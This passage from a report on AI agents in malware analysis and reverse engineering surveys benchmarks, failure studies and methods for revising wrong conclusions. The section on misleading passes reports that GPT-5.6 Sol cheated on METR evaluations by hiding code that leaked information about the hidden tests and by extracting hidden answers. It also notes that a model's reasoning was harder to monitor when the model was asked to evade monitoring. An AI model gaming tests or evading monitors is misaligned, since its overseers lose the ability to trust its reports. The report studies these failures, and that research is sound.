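| None | 2 |

On 69 binaries, four runs of the same model on the same evidence produced both right and wrong submissions. The private grader shows which are right, but a user with an unknown program has no such grader. Spence and colleagues did not test any method of choosing among the submissions, and they describe the choice as an open problem.

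A user who picks the most common result across runs would be right for the 224 binaries with three or four good submissions. The user would also be right for the 23 with two, provided that the failed attempts went wrong in different ways. In that case, this method would be right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for a single run. If the failed attempts tended to make the same mistake, it might not help at all.

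Repetition helped Sol much less. It fully solved the binary in 55.8% of attempts. If attempts were independent, four of them at that rate would succeed at least once on 96% of binaries, but Sol did so on only 68.7%. All four attempts failed on nearly a third of the binaries, so most of Sol's failures were repeatable, and another run would not have exposed them.

Small changes in how testers run a model can affect its results more than repeating the run does. Sol's rate was 55.8% at its highest reasoning effort and 5.8% at medium effort. For Claude Opus 5.5, adding a sentence about how the grader judged malware cleanup to the prompt raised the rate over the whole benchmark from 76.3% to 82.1%, so some of its earlier failures evidently came from misunderstanding the task rather than the malware.

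SRE-Bench grades only the agent's final submission, not the claims it made along the way. The benchmark contains deliberate false leads, including decoy modules and text strings renamed to suggest the wrong purpose. An agent that solves a binary containing a false lead gets the same score whether it believed the lead and later dropped it or never believed it.

### BinaryAudit

In BinaryAudit, agents must determine whether a program contains a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker) and, in most tasks, give the starting address of the function containing it. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, took open-source network programs, added backdoors that a skilled person could find fairly easily, and gave agents the compiled versions.

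At the launch in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44%. In 28% of tests on clean programs, models reported problems that did not exist. For example, Gemini 3 Pro described in detail how one server would execute whatever an attacker typed as a certain option, but the source code only reads that option as a number. Today's leading models would probably do better, given how much scores on SRE-Bench have risen since.

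False alarms matter a great deal when most programs are clean. If one program in a thousand has a backdoor, an agent with a detection rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 28% would raise about 570 false alarms for every backdoor it found. Grabowski and colleagues would want a false alarm rate below 0.001% in practical use. An agent that reliably withdrew unfounded suspicions could get closer to that rate, so the ability to revise matters even in this short task.

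A final score can hide the steps an agent got right before it failed. In one of the failures, the testers had changed dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command sent to it in a certain kind of network packet. Opus 4.6 found the text "/bin/sh" (which starts a command shell), traced it to the right function and saw the command being run. It decided that this was probably how dnsmasq normally runs its scripts, so it moved on to other functions without checking where the command came from, and did not return.

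The agent had found the decisive function and needed one more check to overturn its own explanation. BinaryAudit records this as a missed backdoor, just as it would if the agent had never found the function. Anyone trying to improve the agent would need to distinguish these two failures, because a better search would not have helped here.

### CyberSOCEval and AuditBench

Two other benchmarks give the model its evidence instead of making it search. One of them, *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), has 609 multiple-choice questions about what malware did in a sandbox. The model reads the sandbox report and must select every correct option and no others. The models tested got between 23% and 34% of the questions right. Those trained to reason at length gained less from doing so than they do in mathematics and programming.

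These scores are low partly because a model must judge every option correctly to get a question right. A question can have up to ten options, and a model that judged each of ten options correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only 35% of the time. The scores show that someone who needs a complete and correct list could seldom rely on these models, but not that the models misread most of what was in the reports.

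*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, which uses system logs, the records of what each program on a computer did. Its 51 scenarios, 15 of them entirely harmless, cover four tasks: deciding whether an alert is genuine, and finding how an attacker kept access to a computer, moved to other computers or stole data. The model must explain its decision and give details that the testers can check, such as the time of the event or the name of the stolen file.

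Several of the five models did well at spotting stolen data. Their main problem was that, on the other tasks, they often reported harmless activity as an attack, especially when it involved unusual names or a large number of events. When they correctly identified an attack, their explanations were usually accurate.

AuditBench also shows how much a model's conclusions can depend on the way evidence is presented. Anand and colleagues condensed some of the logs before giving them to the models, in one case from 1.2 million lines to about 5,200. Some models did better on every task with the condensed logs, but others did not. Changing the prompt could also help one model and harm another. Condensing a log removes detail, so the models weren't seeing quite the same evidence. Even so, a team that tests an agent with one prompt and one log format should be cautious about assuming that the agent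 would reach the same conclusions if either changed.

### MalEval

MalEval examines intermediate claims more closely than the other benchmarks do. Zheng and colleagues scored seven models separately on four stages, using 230 malicious Android apps covered by expert reports and 25 harmless apps. Most of the measures are F1 scores, which are high only if the model finds most of what the experts found and adds little that they did not.

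| Stage | What the model does | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Function prioritisation | Ranks functions by how suspicious they are | Evidence score falls by 12 points without the top-ranked 10% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Evidence attribution | Ties specific code to malicious actions | F1 of 30% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Behavioural synthesis | Combines the evidence into behaviours, such as stealing bank details | F1 of 67% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
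| Sample discrimination | Decides whether the app is malicious | 98% of malware recognised (Gemini 2.5 Pro); 88% of false alarms dismissed (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| | Decides what kind of malware it is | F1 of 33% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

The models identified behaviours better than the evidence for them and nearly always recognised malware as malicious, so results did not worsen from stage to stage as we would expect if errors simply accumulated. The measures are not strictly comparable, since choosing from a dozen behaviours is easier than matching an expert's exact evidence. A model that tends to call apps malicious also does well on a set in which nine apps in ten are malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 98% of the malware but dismissed only 48% of the false alarms.

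Still, a model can reach the right verdict on the wrong evidence. When Zheng and colleagues added information such as the app's name, version and signing details in a further test, the share of false alarms that Gemini dismissed rose from 48% to 83%, but its evidence score rose only from 24% to 26%. An agent that has misidentified its reasons for a claim has no reliable basis for deciding when to revise it.

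Zheng and colleagues also read the seven models' reports on 50 malware samples and classified each faulty one by the earliest stage where the reasoning failed. In 34% of the failures, the model missed the decisive evidence. In 24%, it found the evidence but did not connect it into an attack. In 36%, the analysis was sound until the model chose the wrong kind of malware. The model misread the evidence outright in only 4%.

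The test made an early miss hard to repair. The model first summarises and ranks the functions, then writes its report from at most 300 of the top-ranked summaries, so it can't go back for a crucial function it ranked too low. The model's final review mainly checks that the report is complete and properly structured. An agent that could reopen the code might repair some of these misses. The seven models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

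### Do any of these benchmarks test revision?

| Benchmark | What it scores | New evidence supplied in stages? | Repeated runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Final submission, in six parts | No | Yes, four attempts in the tests without safeguards |
| BinaryAudit | Final answer and usually a location | No | None reported at launch |
| CyberSOCEval | Final choice of options | No | Headline scores give no variation between runs |
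| AuditBench | Verdict, supporting details and explanation | No | Main findings give no variation between runs |
| MalEval | Intermediate claims and verdict | No | No, and the settings minimise variation |

None of the five benchmarks tests whether an agent can revise its own conclusions. In SRE-Bench and BinaryAudit, the agent gathers evidence as it works and presumably changes its mind sometimes, but the scores don't record what it believed before. MalEval and AuditBench come closest, since both ask the model to judge an alert that may be false. But the alert represents another system's conclusion, and the model has not yet named any functions or written any notes based on it.

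We therefore have no measured value of d or c for agents in security investigations. The controlled tests measure something similar on artificial problems, and the fast16 benchmark requires revision throughout an investigation but reports no rates. A high score on SRE-Bench is good evidence that an agent makes fewer mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it will repair the ones it makes.

Repeated runs are also less useful if the testers publish only an average. For its benchmark ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran each of 59 investigations into the causes of computer failures three times. The best model in May, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. Averaging makes this score more stable, but a model that always solved the same half of the problems would score about the same as one that solved a different half each time. Users could learn which problems to give the first model, but would have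 to check every answer from the second. Artificial Analysis also found that longer runs were not more accurate.

### When a recorded pass is misleading

All these scores rest on the assumption that an agent that passes a test has done the task. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied widely depending on this assumption. In that June 2026 evaluation, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

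By cheating, METR means that a model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The full set of estimates, with their uncertainty, is:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
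|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

None of these ways of treating cheating attempts is obviously right. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

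We can use the simple model to estimate how false passes affect a long investigation if nobody repairs them. Suppose the agent makes a visible mistake in 10% of stages and repairs 80% of these. In another 5% of stages, it satisfies the check without doing the work. If we count these false passes as correct, as the record does, the probability that all eight stages end up correct is 0.98^8, or 0.85. The true probability is (0.85 + 0.08)^8, or 0.56.

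Careful design can make false passes rarer. Spence and colleagues set agents to look for shortcuts in unfinished versions of SRE-Bench. One agent found a hidden feature of a game by searching the program's text for the feature's name, which the developers had left in by mistake. The audits also found malware cleanup tools that deleted everything. The developers removed both shortcuts, and they keep the grader and the model solutions where the agent can't reach them. A pass on SRE-Bench is therefore fairly credible, although undiscovered shortcuts may remain.

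An analyst with a new piece of malware has no reference solution to hide from the agent. The only checks are those the agent or its operators think of, and the agent can often read or edit them. METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning, which may reveal a plan to cheat, but this safeguard could weaken. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring.

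## Why do agents hold on to wrong conclusions?

When an agent ends an investigation with a wrong conclusion, something usually made the conclusion look right at first, and something later kept the agent from correcting it. These two causes can be quite different. For example, an agent might call a driver a rootkit because it resembles rootkits in the model's training data, then keep that verdict because the evidence against it has dropped out of the context.

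At a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues presented *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a study of how agents fail at reverse engineering. To learn how software makers could protect programs against agents, they examined logs of failed attempts and found four weaknesses in the agents.

### The NDSS study

The study used 24 puzzles from hacking competitions in 2025. Each is a small program that checks its input, and the agent has to work out what input it will accept. The three agents were Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.5), Codex (with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro. They had up to three attempts at each puzzle. Claude Code and Codex attempted the whole set both with and without a decompiler, making five setups.

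Nishizaka and colleagues describe an agent's work as a loop. The agent observes the program by running tools, comprehends it by forming or updating hypotheses, and plans what to do next. The plan determines what the agent observes next, so a wrong hypothesis can keep the agent from seeing the evidence that would correct it.

ChatGPT solved 19 puzzles. Claude Code solved 15 with the decompiler and 17 without, and Codex solved 14 either way. That leaves 41 failures among the 120 combinations of puzzle and setup. Two people independently read the logs of the failures, labelled the weaknesses they saw, and settled disagreements by discussion. A failure could have more than one label, and adding up the published labels gives these totals:

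| Weakness | What the agent does | Failures with this label | Failures with only this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training bias | Forms a wrong hypothesis because it expects patterns common in its training data | 7 | 1 |
| Over-trust in observations | Treats tool output or its own guess as fact without enough checking | 13 | 1 |
| Context limitation | Loses track of earlier evidence as more accumulates | 16 | 9 |
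| Plan persistence | Keeps to a plan that isn't working | 26 | 9 |

Training bias and over-trust explain how an agent gets a wrong idea, but in 18 of the 20 failures with either label, the agent also lost track of evidence or kept to a bad plan. We would expect this if agents usually recover from a wrong idea unless another problem prevents it. Recovery is fairly easy in these puzzles because an agent can run the program to see whether it accepts an answer, but there is no such test for a theory about what a piece of malware is meant to do.

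Nishizaka and colleagues labelled only failures, so we don't know how often the same weaknesses appeared in successful attempts. If successful agents kept to bad plans just as often, plan persistence would not explain the failures. Three puzzles that no agent solved also account for 15 of the 41 failures, so a different choice of puzzles could have changed the ranking.

### Familiar patterns

One puzzle scrambled the order in which its code runs, which made the instructions hard to read directly. Agents often used symbolic execution, a standard technique that treats the input as an unknown and works out which values send the program down each path. There were too many paths to follow, but in some runs the agents kept using the technique anyway. Only ChatGPT solved the puzzle, after more than four hours.

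Relying on familiar patterns also helps agents. Every setup solved a program that hid a well-known kind of pipe puzzle in its code, although only 2.1% of the competing teams had solved it.

In another puzzle, the designers changed what the instruction codes meant in the software that runs WebAssembly, a portable code format. The agents assumed the standard meanings and failed. Human solvers could find the change by checking the original software's published source code. This looks like a clear case of training bias, but the labels for all five failures are over-trust and plan persistence. The categories are evidently not sharply separated, and the count of seven for training bias may be too low.

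Training bias may also be why several models called fast16 a rootkit, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### Observations taken as facts

Agents sometimes see contrary evidence and explain it away. One puzzle has the structure of the encryption method XTEA but contains numbers that resemble those of other methods. In several runs, the agent inferred the wrong method from these numbers and spent its effort testing it. Nishizaka and colleagues report that when such clues led to contradictions, agents tended to stick with the early clue and look for ways to explain the contradictions.

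Standard text in a tool's output can accidentally mislead an agent. *LLMs in der Malware-Analyse*, a German Computer Weekly article that quotes Karsten Hahn of the security company G DATA, describes a test in which GPT-5.1-mini examined a malicious Office document. The model called the document harmless because it contained no macros (small programs embedded in a document), but called the internet domain decalage.info very suspicious. That domain is the website of oletools, the tools the model was using to examine the document, and it appeared in their standard text.

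The model therefore mistook part of the tool's own text for a threat and missed the real one, an attack on Office's old Equation Editor. An investigator who accepted its report might have blocked a harmless website and opened the document. The example involves only one document and a small model, which the testers then dropped because it performed so poorly. But the mistake is easy to make whenever a harness gives the model all of a tool's output as one block of text.

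A decompiler can cause subtler errors. In one of the NDSS puzzles, its output suggested that the program checked its input with a function that it never runs. Several agents analysed that function and derived a false solution. In another puzzle, the decompiler hid details needed to follow the program. Claude Code failed that puzzle with the decompiler but solved it without one.

The comparison with and without a decompiler is close to an experiment on tool artefacts, since it changes one tool and keeps the agent and puzzles the same. Without the decompiler, three puzzles became solvable and one became unsolvable. If removing it had no overall effect and the four results changed by chance, a split at least this uneven would occur five times in eight. The logs are reasonable evidence that the decompiler misled agents on particular puzzles, but the totals don't show that agents do better without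 one.

An agent can also trust a message that reports success. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes records that the security company Check Point obtained from criminals' installations of Artex, a tool for running groups of hacking agents. In one campaign, agents exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives without further instructions from the operator. They sometimes took a successful response from an online service as proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency, although the campaign earned nothing. The agents saw that the service had answered their request and inferred that money had moved, and no one was there to correct them.

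People make similar mistakes when the misleading observation comes from a model. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reports that human experts frequently investigated nonexistent vulnerabilities that a language model had confidently suggested.

### Evidence that gets lost or goes out of date

An agent can't use evidence that is no longer in its context. Claude Code failed the NDSS maze puzzle in both setups, and both failures are labeled only as context limitation. Codex, whose model had twice the context window, solved the puzzle in 11 and 22 minutes. This fits the context explanation, but the two agents also ran different models.

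The "context limitation" label is less convincing for a puzzle that was very difficult to debug. All five setups failed it, and context limitation was again the only label. According to Nishizaka and colleagues, the agents never found a workable way to observe the program. Their repeated attempts may have filled the context, but a larger context window would not have given them the observations they lacked.

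The controlled tests provide better evidence that distance from the original evidence affects how well models update. In BeliefTrack, models were worse at updating when a correction came long after the reading it replaced, even though the whole history was short.

An agent can lose evidence without any visible error. In *Agentic Security* (2026), the developers of Inspectra, a platform for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for security weaknesses), write that nothing had crashed and that their first sign of trouble was a report that contradicted itself. They went on to model several quantities, including the rate at which long sessions lose evidence.

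In penetration testing, a claim can also become false after the agent has correctly recorded it. For example, a password that worked in the morning may fail in the afternoon. Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* covers a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. They found that agents often kept working from outdated information, or filed it under the wrong machine, account or session. When agents failed to move from one computer to another, the researchers traced most of the failures to an outdated picture of the network, in which passwords or routes no longer matched.

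These agents may have reasoned well. "This password opens that server" was a sound conclusion when the agent wrote it down, and nothing in its notes contradicts it later. The agent would have to realise that this kind of claim can go out of date. A malware sample doesn't change the way a server does, but an agent analysing one can still rely on outdated conclusions if it opens an old copy of its annotated database.

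The review's evidence came mostly from laboratories and competition puzzles. The researchers used ChatGPT to help find and screen studies, with people checking the results. They did not keep their exact search queries or a full record of what they excluded, so others can't repeat the selection. The review is probably right that outdated information is a common problem, but it doesn't establish how common it is among agents in general.

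### Plans that the agent does not abandon

Plan persistence is the most common label in the NDSS study, but it describes the agent's behaviour without explaining it. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that an agent reads its own earlier work at every step. After an agent has spent fifty steps on a theory, its context is full of notes, scripts and names that assume the theory is right, and this may make it more likely to continue in the same direction.

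Sometimes the agent may have had nothing better to try. All five setups failed one puzzle, with plan persistence as the only label assigned, but only 0.4% of the competing teams had solved it. Persistence is more clearly a mistake when a better plan was easy to find. In both of its setups, Codex failed a puzzle that 36% of teams had solved, because it misunderstood how to use the files provided and did not correct that misunderstanding.

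The Computer Weekly test suggests that agents hold on to some wrong conclusions but not others. Computer Weekly reports that models were often quick to misjudge whether a sample was harmful and just as quick to change their minds. But errors in important parts of their reports, such as the relationships between files, often remained after five rounds of verification.

The same agent could look stubborn when it works alone and fickle in conversation if it never firmly connected its conclusions to evidence. It would then have little reason to keep a verdict when someone questions it, or to re-examine a claim that nobody has questioned. This is a conjecture, but testers could check it by giving an agent the same contrary evidence with and without an analyst's question.

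### Misdirection built into the sample

A malware author can exploit all these weaknesses deliberately. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes an April 2026 test of how well ordinary obfuscation (disguising code without changing what it does) works against Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers made 22 versions of a small program that checks a password. One version had no disguise, and the others had one or more layers. The model had to recover the password without running the program.

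Two versions hung and could not be scored. Opus 4.6 solved eight of the other 20: the undisguised version, four with one disguise and three with two. It solved none of those with several layers of disguise. Failed attempts cost $4.83 on average, about twice the $2.39 average for successful ones.

All the versions do the same thing, so comparing them tests the effect of obfuscation. The comparison doesn't show how often the agent held on to a false belief, because the score measured only how much of the password check the agent had worked out. A second instance of Opus supervised the work and could stop an agent that seemed stuck, so some agents may have failed because the supervisor stopped them, not because they had reached the limit of what they could do.

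The researchers then had a model write new disguises aimed specifically at Opus 4.6, and repeatedly tested and improved them. Effective disguises were cheap and quick to make, and exploited context limits, budget caps and Opus 4.6's tendency to take shortcuts.

An agent could hold on to a wrong conclusion for any of three reasons. A large amount of irrelevant code can push earlier evidence out of the context. Slow, resource-intensive analysis can use up the budget before the agent reaches the decisive part, so it has to report whatever it believes at that point. If the program contains an easy explanation, an agent inclined to take shortcuts may accept it and stop looking.

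Misdirection of this kind mostly delays an agent. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* calls obfuscation a cost multiplier rather than security, because a program that runs without outside help must contain everything needed to uncover what it hides. An agent that fails on a tight budget might have found the evidence with a larger one, so we can learn little from the failure about whether it would have accepted that evidence.

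### Three failures that look the same

In Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work*, an analysis of hacking agents for the company ProjectDiscovery, the main complaint about benchmarks is that a success rate doesn't tell us how the model behaved. This is a particular problem for revision. Suppose that an agent's final report still calls our driver a rootkit, although the driver contains a table of rules for rewriting code. There are at least three possible reasons:

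| What went wrong | What happened with the driver | What a full record would show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never saw the evidence | It did not open the part of the file that contains the table | No tool output containing the table ever reached the model |
| It saw the evidence and misread it | It took the table for a list of files to hide | The table reached the model, and the agent's next notes or actions treat it as a list of files |
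| It accepted the evidence but did not carry the correction through | It decided that the driver was a patcher, then wrote the report from old notes | The notes contain the corrected verdict, but the files that depend on it did not change |

In the Computer Weekly test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never saw a crucial piece of evidence, the address from which the malware would download its next stage. The model recognised the attack on the Equation Editor and searched all the extracted files for text that looked like a web address. It found nothing because the malware assembles the address only when it runs. If the model had concluded from the empty search that there was no address, it would also have misread the result.

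Agents may also miss evidence because they stop too soon. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* cites a benchmark by the security company Simbian in which some models stopped with queries left because they had concluded they were finished. The fast16 runs also included premature claims that the work was finished.

The final report may not show that the agent never saw the evidence it describes. Elastic warns that a model can make up a verdict from VirusTotal and call a malicious program clean without ever contacting VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. A reader would think the agent had received bad evidence. To catch this, Elastic's test framework records every tool the model calls and the parameters it passes.

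To identify a misreading, an investigator needs the tool calls, their output and some sign of how the agent interpreted that output. In the BinaryAudit test, Opus 4.6 wrote down in the log why it dismissed the backdoor in dnsmasq before it moved on. Written reasoning may not reflect everything that affected a decision, so what the agent does next is a useful second source.

The record should also include the exact text in the model's context at each step. If the harness drops the rule table when it condenses the context, the log of tool output will still show that the model received the table, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the model misread it.

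To check whether an agent made a correction everywhere it applied, an investigator needs the agent's notes, database and report from before and after the correction, and a list of the claims that depended on the old conclusion. If the agent did not record which claims depended on it, someone has to reconstruct the list, and two people might produce different lists.

If the log is unclear, testers can restart the agent from a saved point and show it the raw table. If it changes its verdict, it had probably not seen the table or had lost track of it. If it doesn't, they could explain what the table means. A change then would suggest that the agent had misread the table. If the agent gives the right answer but leaves the old verdict in its files, it has failed to update its earlier work.

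In the Computer Weekly test, GPT-5.1 found the malicious document unusual but saw no clear evidence of harm. When the tester told it to look for the Equation Editor attack, it found the hidden code, ran it in an emulator and reported the download address. The model could interpret the evidence once it knew what to look for. But the instruction revealed the answer, so we can't tell whether the raw evidence alone would have changed its conclusion.

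### What experiments have tested

Nishizaka and colleagues inferred the four weaknesses from logs. Reading logs is a good way to discover possible causes, but a person who knows that an attempt failed can find a bad decision in almost any long log. To show that a weakness caused a failure, testers have to change only the suspected cause and see whether the result changes.

Experiments of this kind exist for obfuscation and, on a very small scale, for decompilers. BeliefTrack uses artificial problems to test the effect of the distance between a reading and its correction. *ATOBench* (2026) has a design suited to testing over-trust. It compares a penetration-testing agent's behavior under honest and deceptive conditions. The agent's instructions do not reveal how the testers have altered the target's responses, so a difference in behavior would show how much the agent relies on those responses.

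*ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out scientific research, could separate inherited errors from new ones because it tests agents in two modes. In one, the agent works through seven stages and builds on its own results, which it may revise. In the other, it starts each stage with correct results from the earlier stages. If an agent does well at a stage when it starts from correct results but badly when it starts from its own, the difference comes from earlier mistakes that it did not repair.

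No one has yet run such an experiment on plan persistence, the most common weakness in the NDSS study. Testers could stop an agent that has settled on a wrong theory and give a fresh copy of the same model all the tool output the agent has collected, but not its notes or reasoning. If fresh copies usually reached the right conclusion while the original agents kept the wrong one, the agents' own earlier work would be the likely cause. If the fresh copies made the same mistake, the evidence or the model's training would be the more likely cause.

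## Which working methods make revision more reliable?

An agent may end up with a wrong conclusion because a tool gave it misleading output, because it claimed more than its evidence supported, or because claims that depended on a mistake weren't updated after the mistake was corrected. Researchers and practitioners have proposed methods to address each problem. Only one of the four methods below comes with accuracy figures of its own, which measure how many wrong claims reach the final report. Nobody has tested any of the four by planting a false conclusion and measuring how many of the resulting errors the agent corrects.

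### Comparing tools

SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes a system for analysing macOS malware that tries to catch tool artefacts before they reach the report. Four reverse-engineering tools (radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro) each have their own agent, and another agent, the orchestrator, passes work between them. The process has four steps:

1. A script runs each tool and saves everything it can extract, including text strings, imported functions and cross-references. The agent doesn't choose what to look up, so it can't miss something because it never asked.
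2. The four agents work one after another. Each reads its own tool's output and a shared document from the agents before it, marks earlier claims "agree" or "disagree", and adds its own findings. The document has separate tables for verified, doubtful and rejected claims.
3. In a second round, called the Gauntlet, agents review each other's claims in a different order. The IDA Pro agent gives the final verdict.
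4. A report-writing agent describes the claims that survived, with an address and a piece of decompiled code for each capability.

In a test on the SysJoker malware, radare2 displayed part of a server address as "/api/req_res", but the Ghidra agent found that the program contained "/api/req/res". A defender who searched network logs for the first version would have found nothing. In other tests, the Gauntlet rejected a supposed Tor address that was ordinary text from the Go programming language and a "download" command that existed only in Binary Ninja's output.

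The method can also preserve a true finding that most of the agents missed. In a WizardUpdate sample, only the Ghidra agent found a set of disguised strings. The other agents confirmed the strings after the system told them to decide whether the Ghidra agent was right or hallucinating.

SentinelOne gives these examples but no accuracy rates, so we don't know how many artefacts got through, or how many true claims the agents rejected because of the instruction to be "highly skeptical". SysJoker was also a known sample, and the models may have seen public reports about it in training.

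The system is better at rejecting a claim than at tracing how the rejection affects other claims. In the Gauntlet, the agents read the shared document rather than the raw disassembly, so they are less likely to catch a mistake that everyone accepted in the first round. The table of rejected claims records which tool rejected each one and why, but SentinelOne doesn't mention any record of which other claims relied on the rejected claim.

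Because of an early bug, a tool's script printed "Analysis complete" even when the tool had failed, and the agent then drew nonsensical findings from an empty file. The scripts now stop with an error message. Without that fix, an agent could easily have mistaken a tool's failure for evidence that the malware lacked some feature.

The orchestrator and report writer use Claude Opus 4.6, and the tool agents use the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. This costs roughly 30% to 50% more than using Sonnet throughout. A tool agent can take in over 100,000 tokens in the first round, while one reviewer in the Gauntlet used about 44,000. SentinelOne doesn't give a price per sample or compare the system with a single agent that has all four tools.

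### Structured evidence

*Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to make an agent revisit its early verdicts when it later learns something relevant. The paper includes a worked example but no implementation.

The method divides a question into claims and grades the evidence for and against each claim separately as none, weak or strong. The nine possible pairs of grades form a lattice, in which the join of two pairs keeps the higher grade for each kind of evidence. For example, joining (weak, none) with (none, strong) gives (weak, strong), meaning weak evidence for the claim and strong evidence against it.

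The harness keeps a list of claims to assess and records which claims bear on each other. When the grades of one claim change, the harness puts the connected claims back on the list. The analysis ends when the list is empty.

The example is an invented program that receives requests to transfer money. It uses one outside library to parse each request and another to check its signature, then passes the data to its own transfer code. The source code of both libraries is unavailable. The agent has to decide whether only signed, valid and safely structured data can reach the transfer code. The full trace has seven claims and twelve steps, and this table follows four of the claims (support first, then refutation):

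| Step | What the agent does | The parser is safe | The signature check covers all that the transfer code needs | The components are safe together | The program meets its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the parser's documentation | weak, none | | | |
| 2 | Reads the signature library's documentation, which omits some needed checks | | none, weak | | |
| 5 | Combines the findings so far | | | none, weak | |
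| 6 | Assesses the whole program | | | | none, weak |
| 7 | Searches for a specific kind of flaw in the parser and finds a security advisory | weak, strong | | | |
| 8 | Rechecks the signature library | | none, strong | | |
| 9 | Combines the findings again | | | none, strong | |
| 10 | Reassesses the whole program | | | | none, strong |

In step 3, which the table leaves out, the agent finds that the transfer code performs no checks. By step 5 it has therefore established that nothing later in the program would catch a malformed object from the parser. This gives it something specific to look for when it returns to the parser in step 7. Its first search was broad and found no problem. Steps 11 and 12 change nothing, so the analysis ends.

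The process has to end because a claim's grades can rise at most four times, twice on each side. Seven claims can therefore change at most 28 times (they change 11 times in the example). This doesn't guarantee that the final grades are right. Mitchell and Wang note that an agent that consistently misjudges evidence will still do so, although its errors will be easier to see. The result may also depend on the order in which the agent assesses the claims.

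#### What if the evidence was wrong?

Suppose the advisory turns out to concern a different version of the parser. Under the basic method, the parser claim stays at (weak, strong), because a join never lowers a grade. New supporting evidence could raise it to (strong, strong), which would look like a conflict even though the advisory doesn't apply. Lowering the parser claim's grade by hand wouldn't be enough, because the claims about the components and the whole program have their own grades, which would stay at "strong".

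Mitchell and Wang suggest two ways to allow downward revision. In bounded replacement, the agent may lower grades or retract claims a limited number of times. In epochal recomputation, the harness waits until the analysis has settled, records which grades were wrong and why, resets the affected claims to (none, none), and starts a new round. Epochal recomputation resembles how BeliefTrack's verifier recalculates its answer from the corrected evidence.

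In our example, the harness should reset the claims about the parser, the combined components and the whole program. The signature claim should keep its grades, because the evidence in step 8 came from that library's own documentation. The program might well fail again in the new round, since the transfer code still checks nothing and the signature check doesn't make up for that. The revision would then leave the final verdict unchanged but remove one of the reasons for it.

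Identifying the affected claims is the difficult part. The links between claims help, but following them mechanically from the parser would also lead to the signature claim. The harness would need to record which evidence each grade rests on, as a truth maintenance system does. Mitchell and Wang recommend marking each piece of evidence as active, superseded or retracted.

They also describe a finer lattice that grades evidence by how well it has been checked. From lowest to highest, the five levels are the model's own judgement, a located source, a source confirmed to apply to this program, agreement among independent sources, and direct checking by a tool or person. An analyst could then ignore everything below the third level, including an advisory that nobody had matched to the parser's version, so it would never need to be withdrawn. But if the agent had wrongly confirmed the version,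 the original problem would remain.

### Grounding claims in code

Many wrong claims about malware start from a real observation. An app that asks for access to text messages might steal them, but it might also be a messaging app. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Malaika*, present a system for Android malware that tries to stop agents from making this kind of leap. It has three kinds of grounding:

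- **Domain grounding** divides the work as human analysts might. An Explorer agent investigates a suspicious function and proposes what it does. A Reviewer agent then accepts the finding or sends it back for more evidence, and a Summarizer may use only accepted findings.
- **Semantics grounding** uses conventional program analysis to choose where to start and to show the Explorer what a function does and which other functions call it.
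- **Knowledge grounding** makes the Explorer look up each behaviour in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, after it has found the behaviour in the code. It may not name a technique from memory.

Qian and colleagues tested Malaika on the 255 apps of MalEval, a benchmark several of them had helped build. Malaika's F1 score for identifying behaviours was 69%, compared with 62% and 57% for two earlier systems. Its score for naming the kind of malware was 46%, compared with 27% and 29%. All three systems misclassified every rootkit.

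They also had several systems name the ATT&CK techniques used by 20 malicious apps, three times per app. Recall is the share of the known techniques that a system named, and precision is the share of its answers that were on the reference list:

| System | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | False attributions | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.6 | 67.6 | 37 | $0.33 |
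| Without domain grounding | 18.6 | 66.8 | 22 | $0.13 |
| Without semantics grounding | 13.2 | 27.9 | 121 | $0.12 |
| Without knowledge grounding | 16.0 | 31.7 | 97 | $0.19 |
| Without the Reviewer only | 25.6 | 65.0 | 40 | $0.17 |
| Codex with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.3 | 19.7 | 171 | $0.34 |
| Malaika with GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 42.1 | 57 | $1.67 |
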